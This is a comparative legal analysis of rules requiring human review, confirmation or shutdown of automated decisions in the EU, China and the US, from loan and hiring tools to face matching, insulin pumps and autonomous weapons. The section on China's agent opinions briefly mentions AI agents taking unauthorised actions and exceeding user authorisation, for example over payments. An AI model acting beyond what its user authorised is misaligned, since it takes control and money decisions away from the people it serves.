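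After this judgment, a loan officer's signature no longer protects the firm that supplied the score. But the Court did not quantify "draws strongly", so a bank that weighs the score alongside income and savings can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. It is also unclear how much the judgment adds when an employer runs a ranking tool itself. The same organisation then produces the score and signs the rejection, so a court might go back to asking what the manager did.

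The text of Article 22 has not changed since 2016, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to data law that is separate from the package that delayed the AI Act's duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have shared some of this concern. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to leave the article's structure unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text from 21 May, included a new version of the article, but one that seems to keep the individual's right as its starting point.

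The May text would mostly affect the contract exception. At present, a lender that lets software decide alone must show that this is "necessary" for the contract, which is hard to show if a loan officer could have made the same decision. Under the draft preamble, the fact that a human could decide would not prevent the lender from using software alone. A lender with several equally effective automated methods would have to choose a less intrusive one. The text would make it easier to automate decisions lawfully, but it would not redefine "solely", so the dispute over symbolic reviewers would continue.

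None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October. That position may differ in detail from the May draft. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February and that the two sides can start negotiating only after that.

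Human involvement matters much less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system falls under Annex III because of its provider's intended purpose. A reviewer does not alter that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". If a manager carefully reviews a ranking tool's output before rejecting an applicant, the rejection may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the tool is still high-risk. The AI Act requires the provider to make the manager's review possible and the employer to staff it, and the review does not exempt either company from those duties.

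The way people work with an Annex III system can indirectly help its provider obtain the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk. It can help show that the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that it improves work a person has already finished. But the European Commission says a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules would not work either, because the Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

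In hiring, according to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026), the draft lists job-matching and ranking tools as high-risk, along with software that scores applicants' answers. Tools that schedule interviews or extract information from CVs can qualify for the exemption, as can software that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications. Software that works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job does more than a narrow procedural task. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

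The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Comments on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have published a final version by early December. The passage on human involvement would probably remain in a revised version, because Article 6(2) classifies systems by their listed uses.

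China's closest counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. If an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let the organisation decide "only" (仅) by automated means. The wording on explanations does not include "only", so a bank customer could plausibly ask for one even if a loan officer had signed the loan rejection. The officer's involvement might, however, defeat the right to refuse.

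The statute defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to analyse or assess people's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and to make decisions. It does not specify how much a loan officer, for example, must do before a decision is no longer "only" automated. A court could adopt the European view that token human involvement does not count, but Article 24 does not require it to.

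California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules. A business lets technology "substantially replace" human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who knows the software well and can overrule it, but reads only the scores, would not meet this standard.

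The more precise rules are also narrower. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the final version, adopted in 2025 after heavy criticism from business, dropped that category. A lender whose staff meet all the conditions is now outside the rules for automated decisions, even if a score influenced every refusal.

New York City's test instead depends on how much the software influences the decision. Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement. A tool that counts for 60% of the result is therefore covered even if a person also interviews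 the candidate. If the tool and the interview each count for 40%, the tool may escape the law because it doesn't outweigh the interview. The employer sets the weights, and those it writes down may have little to do with how its managers use the ranking. Few employers have published the audits that the law requires.

Colorado's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, has the lowest threshold in this group. Its duties apply when an AI system makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. A factor is substantial if AI generates it, it assists in the decision and it can alter the outcome. Almost any ranking tool an employer uses would meet this definition. The Act excludes some systems that detect patterns in past decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. This exclusion resembles one of the grounds for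 exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act.

The 2025 amendment that delayed the Act did not change these definitions. Legislators planned to rework them, so the 2024 wording shows what they originally wanted but may not reflect what an employer must do now.

Under memorandum M-25-21, the test is whether AI output was a "principal basis" for a decision. Even when a caseworker has signed a benefits refusal, the agency has to ask whether the caseworker would have had much reason to refuse without the software. The Court of Justice left a similar question to national judges in SCHUFA.

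### What the affected person can demand

When software lawfully decides alone on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires safeguards that include at least "the right to obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should again be able to change the result, and should consider anything the person adds.

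Article 22(3) provides a right to human review for people whom software refused alone and with legal permission. If a manager really made the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no right under it to a second opinion. An applicant who wants a human review may well have to argue that no human was involved in the original decision. If software rejected her alone and none of the exceptions applied, the rejection was unlawful, and she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but Article 22(3) was not written for that situation.

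The GDPR is stronger on explanations. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that under this article she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not tell from it what had counted against her. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

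Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation for decisions in which a human took part. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant could use Article 86 even if a manager read every CV, as long as the manager based the choice partly on the AI system's ranking.

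Article 86 gives an applicant a right to an explanation, but not to a review of her application. It does not apply where other EU law already provides that explanation. It also depends on the high-risk classification, so an applicant can hardly rely on it before 2 December 2027. Article 26(11), which starts on the same date, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Without that notice, many people would not know that a system had been involved.

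Platform workers have a fuller procedure under EU Directive 2024/2831, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. A driver can ask for a written explanation of an important decision that an automated system took or supported, and then request a review. The platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. Because the directive also covers decisions that a system only supported, Uber could not avoid a review by showing that its risk team had done a thorough job.

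The Chinese law is less specific about what follows an objection. Article 24 lets people refuse a decision made by software alone, and presumably someone at the organisation must then decide. But the article sets no deadline, doesn't describe the reviewer and doesn't require a different result. Article 50 adds some procedure: organisations must set up convenient ways for people to exercise their rights and give reasons when they reject a request, and the person rejected can sue. If a rejected borrower sued, the court would have to decide how the lender should have responded to the borrower's refusal of the automated decision.

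China's algorithm recommendation provisions have a different purpose. As 解 and colleagues summarise them, services must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic to them. Article 17 also lets users delete the tags used to target them, and requires an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Article 22 requires an accessible complaints channel with a published procedure and time limits for replies. These rules give users more control over their feeds than many Western services offered in 2022, but they do not help someone who wants a person to reconsider a refused loan.

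In California, a business covered by the new rules must tell people in advance that it will use automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People can opt out, and on request the business must explain the logic it used and how the output affected the decision. Instead of offering the opt-out, the business may let people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. That reviewer must know how to interpret the output and consider any relevant information, including anything the person appealing submits.

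A rejected job applicant in California may have no right to human review, even though the state has one of the most carefully written definitions of a human reviewer. An employer need not offer an opt-out for hiring decisions if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. It need not offer a human appeal either, because offering one is only another way to be exempt from the opt-out requirement. The applicant still has the right to notice and to an explanation.

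New York City gives job applicants even less. Employers must have an independent auditor test an automated hiring tool for bias, and must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but under the city's rules employers do not have to provide an alternative process.

Colorado's 2024 text gives people a right to appeal. After an adverse decision, the deployer must disclose the main reasons and how the AI contributed, and let the person correct wrong data. The appeal must allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal would be against the person's interests, for example because a delay could endanger their life. Human review of a job application is probably always technically feasible, because a reviewer can read a CV even if nobody can reconstruct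 what the model did. The Act does not expressly require the reviewer to be able to change the result, although the word "appeal" suggests it.

Under memorandum M-25-21, federal agencies must give people affected by high-impact AI access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative effects, when appropriate. An agency can use an existing appeals process, which is sensible for benefits because those processes predate the software by decades. But the reviewer may see only the final refusal and not the score behind it. The Biden administration's memorandum also required agencies to notify people harmed by certain AI decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human, but the 2025 minimum practices include neither requirement. M-25-21 gives the public no enforceable rights, so a person who never gets the promised review must seek a remedy under other law, such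 as the statute that governs the benefit.

### Whether the exit for human involvement rewards nominal review

Critics of these laws object that exempting decisions with human involvement encourages organisations to hire the cheapest reviewers they can find. A bank that openly automates loan refusals must find a legal basis, explain its system and offer a review. If it pays someone to approve 200 of the same refusals an hour, it may owe none of this. Customers get the same decisions but lose the right to complain about them, so on this view the law makes people worse off by trying to keep humans involved. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because even a careful, honest reviewer may defer to the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the law may require a human decision when a machine in fact determines its direction.

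Defenders of exempting decisions that involve a human can point to definitions that set several conditions for that involvement. A bank clerk who approves 200 refusals an hour cannot plausibly have analysed each score and the other relevant information, so California would treat the decisions as automated. The European authorities' guidelines lead to the same result, and Uber lost on similar grounds even though no statute listed the conditions. Reviewers need to meet the requirements for authority, knowledge and analysis together, because otherwise a bank could appoint a senior manager who never opens a file, or an excellent analyst whom nobody has to listen to.

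California's conditions work well against the crudest arrangements but are less convincing for ordinary ones, in which a competent employee spends two minutes on a file, glances at the salary, and agrees with the score. The state sets no minimum time and does not say how deep an analysis must go. More awkwardly, the bank itself first assesses whether its reviewers meet the conditions. If it concludes that they do, it sends no notice, and the customer never learns that there was a conclusion to challenge. The Uber drivers at least knew that they had lost their accounts and could suspect an automated decision. An applicant who receives a polite rejection has much less reason to suspect one.

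Legislators can avoid the problem by applying the duties even when a human has decided conscientiously. Article 86 of the AI Act and Colorado's "substantial factor" test largely do this, letting a person demand an explanation or, in Colorado, an appeal. But the duties then cover many decisions in which software played a modest role, and a small employer might reasonably resent having to run an appeals process because a program sorted its applications. The burden seems justified for explanations, since an employer that knows why it rejected someone can usually say so in a paragraph. A full second review of every rejection takes more work, and there is a better case for limiting it to decisions where the first human did little.

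The strongest protection on paper would give people an explanation whether or not a human was involved in the decision, and a review by someone who can change the result. The EU comes close to this for platform workers, and Colorado's 2024 text would have come close for everyone else. Most of the other rules lack at least one of the two.

| Rule | Who can ask | When | Who reviews | Must the reviewer be able to change the result? |
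|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** GDPR, Article 22(3) | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision based on a contract or consent | After the decision | A human acting for the organisation | Yes, according to the authorities' guidelines; the article does not say so expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider a significant decision based on most Annex III systems harmful to them | After the decision; in practice from 2 December 2027 | Nobody; the deployer only explains | No review |
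| Directive 2024/2831 | Platform workers | After the decision; reply within two weeks | The platform | The platform must correct or compensate for a decision that infringes the worker's rights |
| **China:** Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | People whose rights and interests an automated decision greatly affects | No time specified | Not specified; refusal implies a human decision | Not specified |
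| Algorithm recommendation provisions | Users of the service | At any time, for the off switch and complaints | The provider's complaints channel | Not specified |
| **US:** California privacy rules | People facing a significant automated decision, with exceptions for hiring | After the decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out; from January 2027 | A human the business designates | Yes |
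| New York City Local Law 144 | Applicants and employees who live in the city | Before use of the tool | Nobody; they may request another process, which the employer can refuse | No review |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | People facing an adverse consequential decision | After the decision | A human, if technically feasible | Not stated, though an appeal implies it |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | People whom high-impact federal AI affects | After a negative effect, when appropriate | A human in a new or existing agency process | Not stated, though an appeal implies it |

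## Decisions that a human must make or confirm

A right to human review usually helps only after the harm is done, as when a bank has refused a loan and the customer asks someone to look again. Stricter clauses reserve the decision for a person, so the software's output should have no effect until someone acts on it. Lawmakers and officials have mostly kept such clauses for areas like face recognition, courts, medicine and weapons, and none of the clauses below covers hiring decisions.

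The strictness of such a clause depends on its details. If an insurer's doctor must sign every refusal to cover treatment but can do so without reading the patient's file, her signature adds little oversight. The table shows who must make or confirm which decisions, whether that person must examine the evidence, and which exceptions apply.

| Rule | Who must act | On what | Must they examine the evidence independently? | Exceptions and limits |
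|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent, trained people with authority | Any action based on a remote biometric identification | Yes, separately, though both may see the system's match first | Police, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate |
| **China:** Implementation Opinions on agents, point 6 | The user | Decisions reserved to users or needing their authorisation; final say over the rest | Not specified | No list of which decisions fall in which class |
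| Supreme People's Court opinions, 2022 | Judges | Court rulings | Not specified; AI results serve only as a reference | None |
| Rules on online medical care, 2022 | The treating doctor | Consultations and prescriptions | Not specified, but the doctor must act personally | Online care only |
| **US:** California medical necessity rule | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Yes, including the patient's history and circumstances | Employers' self-insured health plans |
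| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Use of force | Not for each target | Cyber weapons and mines, among others |
| **US and China:** nuclear statement, 2024 | A human, not further specified | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not specified | None stated |

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which Recital 17 describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a camera that checks everyone entering a football stadium against a list of banned supporters. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo is not covered, because it only verifies that she is who she claims to be.

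Under Article 14(5), if the stadium system flags a man in the queue, the club may not turn him away on that basis until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. This goes further than Article 14(4), which only requires the provider to make the five abilities possible, because the oversight measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. A provider could keep the alert locked until two stewards have logged in and confirmed it, or put the two checks in the instructions for the club to carry out. Both options are open because paragraph 5 relies on the same two types of measure as the rest of the article.

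"Separately" probably means that each steward must compare the photos rather than countersign a colleague's conclusion. But according to Recital 73 of the preamble, in the copy published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may include the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

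The steward at the screen can therefore be the first checker, and the colleague at the next desk can be the second. Both may see the system's proposed match before they look at the photos, and the paragraph does not stop the second from seeing that the first has clicked "confirm". Legislators could have required the second person to judge the photos without knowing the system's match or the first person's decision. They seem to have assumed that a second reviewer catches mistakes the first one misses, which experiments could test.

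The exception to the two-person rule matters more than these details. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are exempt only if a law makes that judgment, but police and border guards are the most obvious users of this technology. Private organisations, such as football clubs, must already meet the GDPR's strict conditions for using biometric data, and many cannot. The users who cannot be exempted are therefore probably rare, and their mistakes, such as turning away a football supporter, tend to do less harm than a wrong police identification, which may put someone in a cell overnight.

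There is a case for the exception when an officer has seconds to find an armed suspect in a crowd and no trained colleague is nearby. That case is weaker because the preamble allows the second person to work for a different organisation, and a police force could have an officer at a central office confirm matches for several stations. Urgency hardly justifies the exception when someone is searching old footage the next morning.

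Exempt police forces must still involve a person, because Articles 5 and 26 of the Act prohibit decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, whether the police searched live or recorded images. For live identification in public places, Recital 35 says that a judge or an independent authority should expressly authorise each use, in principle beforehand. In urgent cases the police can start first, but Article 5 requires them to request authorisation within 24 hours. Authorisation protects people against unjustified searches, but the match still needs checking, because whoever authorises the search does not decide whether the person the police stop is the suspect.

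### What a user must decide for an agent

China's Implementation Opinions on agents, which are soft law, extend the idea of reserved decisions to ordinary users. Point 6, in the translation by Geopolitechs, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and the final say over it. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. In the official questions and answers published by Sinocism, a CAC official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions have brought risks, including unauthorised actions.

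Suppose the owner of a small furniture company has an agent handle its bills. A timber supplier emails an invoice for RMB 48,000. The agent drafts a payment order, schedules it for the 30th and sends the money that day.

An agent is almost certainly allowed to draft the order alone, since no money moves and the owner can delete the draft. It is less clear whether the agent may schedule the payment alone. A calendar entry is harmless if the owner must still approve the payment on the 30th. But if the money leaves automatically on that date, scheduling the payment is the decision that matters.

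Point 6 does not assign payments to a class or set an amount above which the owner must act, so the payment could fall into any of the three classes. A cautious regulator might reserve all transfers to the owner, a bank might require authorisation, and a software company might let the agent settle a routine bill from a known supplier on its own. Point 4 mentions "compliant payments", but only as a research topic for networks of agents.

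Even if payments need authorisation, the Opinions do not specify what form it should take. The owner could approve this invoice on the 30th, or she could have told the agent in January to pay every known supplier up to RMB 50,000, in which case she has authorised the payment without seeing the invoice. Approving each payment individually may not do much to prevent fraud either, because Point 6 does not require her to look at the invoice itself. If a fraudster has sent a copy of the supplier's invoice with a different account number, she may approve it from a one-line summary such as "timber, RMB 48,000".

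The "final say" is particularly hard to interpret for payments because they can be difficult to reverse. If it means a veto, the agent has to warn the owner before paying and give her time to object, which makes the payment hardly autonomous. If it only means that she can tell the agent to undo a payment afterwards, she may not be able to get the money back.

It is also unclear who should draw the boundaries. Point 11 has regulators determine where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, but relies on self-assessment and industry self-regulation in lower-risk fields such as office work. A bookkeeping agent is office software that moves money, so it could belong to either group. The standards committee's July guidance leaves such choices to organisations, so the furniture company might end up deciding which group applies. Geopolitechs lists automatic payments, file deletion and customer emails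 among the product features that may become regulatory questions.

Some of this vagueness is sensible. A fixed rule for all payments would treat an RMB 30 subscription the same as the purchase of a factory, and sector regulators are better placed to set thresholds. But until they do, companies can claim to follow the Opinions whether their agents ask for confirmation before every payment or never ask at all.

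### Judges, doctors and insurers

Chinese rules for courts are much firmer. In opinions issued in December 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace a judge's ruling, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results may serve only as a reference. Judges must make the rulings and bear responsibility for them, and they may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. The opinions make no exception for small claims or other routine cases.

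The same document encourages courts to use software that recommends similar cases, helps to draft judgments and warns when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. A judge in a theft case might receive a draft with a sentence of 14 months and a warning when she changes it to eight. She can still impose eight months, but the document also allows AI results to be used as a reference in supervising judges' work, so she might have to explain the change to a superior when she would not have had to explain accepting the draft. The rule requires the judge to make the ruling, but it doesn't require her to form a view of the case before she sees the draft.

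China's rules on online medical care may avoid this problem. Trial rules from the National Health Commission and the agency for traditional Chinese medicine, dated February 2022, require doctors to verify their identity before they see patients online. AI software may not impersonate or replace the doctor. The treating doctor must issue prescriptions personally, and the rules strictly forbid using AI to generate them automatically. On a July 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), AI safety specialist Brian Tse cited such a ban as a recent measure by "the Beijing government". Tse may have meant the city's own regulations, since the national ban was already three years old.

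The wording of the prescription ban permits two readings. On the strict reading, the ban also covers drafts, so the doctor would have to choose the drug and dose without seeing a machine's suggestion, and automation bias could not affect her choice. On the looser reading, software may fill in the form as long as the doctor checks and issues the prescription, because it is then not "automatic". The looser reading would save doctors time, but it would turn the ban into another requirement that a human confirm the machine's output.

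California's Senate Bill 1120 is the most specific about what evidence a human reviewer must consider. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history.

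An insurer's reviewer therefore cannot simply agree when software flags a knee scan as unnecessary. If the patient has already had six weeks of physiotherapy and the treating doctor suspects a torn ligament, she has to consider both. A psychiatrist with no relevant experience would probably not be competent to decide. The law does not set a minimum time for the review or stop the insurer from showing the reviewer the software's conclusion first.

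The rule seems to let insurers approve care automatically, because its sentence on determinations refers to an older provision about who may deny or modify requests. Read alone, that sentence might require a clinician for approvals too. Leaving approvals out makes sense, since patients rarely need protection from quick approvals. Federal law creates a larger gap by preventing states from applying their insurance rules to self-insured employers, which pay for their workers' care themselves. Two Californians with the same knee injury can therefore have different rights if only one works for a self-insured employer.

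### Human judgment over the use of force

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14(5) therefore doesn't require an army in the EU to have two people confirm a face match, although other law, including the law of war, still applies. A company that sells the same recognition software to a police force must comply with the Act for that use.

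In the United States, the main text on weapons is the Department of Defense directive reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its design standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve each strike, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

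The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon then guides itself to them. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, so a person can watch and halt an engagement.

A commander might send an autonomous drone to destroy radar vehicles within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The drone picks the vehicles, and nobody has to look at the image of a vehicle before the drone attacks it. The commander has already decided why, where and when to use force and with which weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive uses "human judgment" to mean this broader involvement, not manual control. The weapon must keep to a time and area consistent with the commander's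 intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the reissued directive kept the phrase from the 2012 version and missed a chance to clarify ambiguities. The flexibility is justified in some cases. A ship's crew cannot confirm every incoming missile in a mass attack, whereas officers planning an attack on a building may have days. But the standard is hard to breach because the directive specifies no minimum level of judgment.

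The procedural requirements are more definite. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms.

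The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2026 defence act (text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*) requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers, but Congress does not have to approve them. The department must also report changes to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days.

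The January 2023 text may soon change, if it has not already. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. As of early December, the department does not seem to have published a new version. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable" and for commanders who remain accountable. It does not repeat the phrase about human judgment, but it does not order the phrase removed either, so the update could keep it.

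Congress may also put the standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This would be a considerable change, because the directive only requires that weapons allow such judgment. The draft would also require human supervision and records of how a system selected its targets. It would still leave the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided case by case, and it largely supports wider use of autonomous weapons.

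The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion and mainly requires it to update the directive. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was a committee text. Any new law will also have to deal with definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

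### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract could in principle demand more human control than the directive does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The two sides also disagreed about domestic surveillance.

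According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. These positions conflict because fully autonomous weapons can be lawful. Under its terms, the Pentagon could put Claude in a weapon that selects its own targets if the weapon passed the required reviews, and the Pentagon writes the rules for those reviews.

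After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one such designation unlawful. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk.

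On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The September ruling concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it does not settle how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs. NSPM-11 is clearer about who should decide. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. The argument for this is that a democratic government should control its own weapons and cannot let a supplier disable them during an operation. Anthropic argues that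 companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even if Anthropic won, its conditions would cover only its own models, and the Pentagon could buy from a supplier with fewer objections.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement rather than a treaty, with no means of verification and no consequence for a breach. Still, it is a rare case of the United States and China publicly agreeing that a machine should not make a particular decision.

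The statement does not define "human control" or specify which human must exercise it. It could mean that the president personally orders a launch, or that an officer approves one under instructions written years earlier. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, and leaves open whether AI may detect an incoming attack, choose targets or recommend a response. A leader would still formally control the decision even with ten minutes to respond and an AI system's assessment as the only evidence of an attack.

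In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration went further than the Lima statement, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That should include at least some of the work of assessing an attack. The Senate committee's 2026 draft is closer to the Lima statement. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

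## Powers to stop or take over a running system

A confirmation requirement protects people only at the moment of decision. A system that runs for hours can go wrong between decisions, and somebody then has to stop it or take over. The rules use words such as "stop", "suspend" and "intervene" for four different acts: rejecting a single output, pausing the system, bringing it to a safe state and withdrawing it from use.

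The choice between these acts can be a matter of life and death for a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin. Her automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. If it proposes an extra dose she thinks is too large, she can reject that dose and leave the pump running. If her blood sugar is falling, she can pause delivery for half an hour. But pumps deliver fast-acting insulin that wears off within hours, so leaving the pump off overnight could cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

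A safe state for the pump might therefore be a low, fixed dose that her doctor set in advance, plus an alarm loud enough to wake her. But if faulty software has already given her too much insulin, the fixed dose adds to the overdose. The designer has to decide how the pump should respond to each fault long before anyone presses a button. Withdrawal needs preparation too, because a hospital that takes thirty pumps out of use must have another way to give those patients insulin.

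| Rule | Power or duty | Who may trigger it | How fast | Must anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | People the deployer assigns to oversight | No time limit | Yes, the provider, by a method it chooses |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Suspend use | The deployer | No separate limit; it must report the risk without undue delay | No |
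| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable | The developer | No fixed time for the withdrawal | The developer tests the model and its safeguards |
| **China:** human-like AI measures, Article 13 | Intervene in a crisis and contact someone close to the user | The provider | Promptly | The safety assessment must cover it |
| Human-like AI measures, Article 19 | End the conversation | The user | Promptly | No specific test |
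| Human-like AI measures, Article 24 | Restrict or suspend a dangerous service | The provider | No time limit | No specific test |
| Opinions on agents, points 2 and 10 | Intercept and block an agent's actions | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Circuit breakers and one-click control | No binding assignment | No binding limit | No binding duty |
| **US:** M-25-21, fail-safe | Limit significant harm | A person or an automatic mechanism | Not specified | General testing before use; no specific test |
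| M-25-21, discontinuation | Stop using non-compliant AI safely | The agency | No time limit once a problem appears | No |
| California SB 243 | Refer a user in crisis to outside help | The operator, usually through software | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts | No |
| California SB 53 | Plan for and report serious incidents | The developer | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No test of a shutdown |

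### Halting and suspending high-risk systems in the EU

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act sets out the last of the overseers' five abilities. In the text published by the European Commission, they can intervene in a running system or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, so a switch that simply cut an insulin pump's power would not satisfy the wording.

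The Act does not define a safe state. For the ranking tool, it would probably mean that no more rejection emails go out and the remaining applications wait for a person. If the manager stops the tool after it has rejected 90 people, those rejections stand until someone finds the applications and reopens them. Reopening them is closer to reversing outputs under point (d) of the same paragraph.

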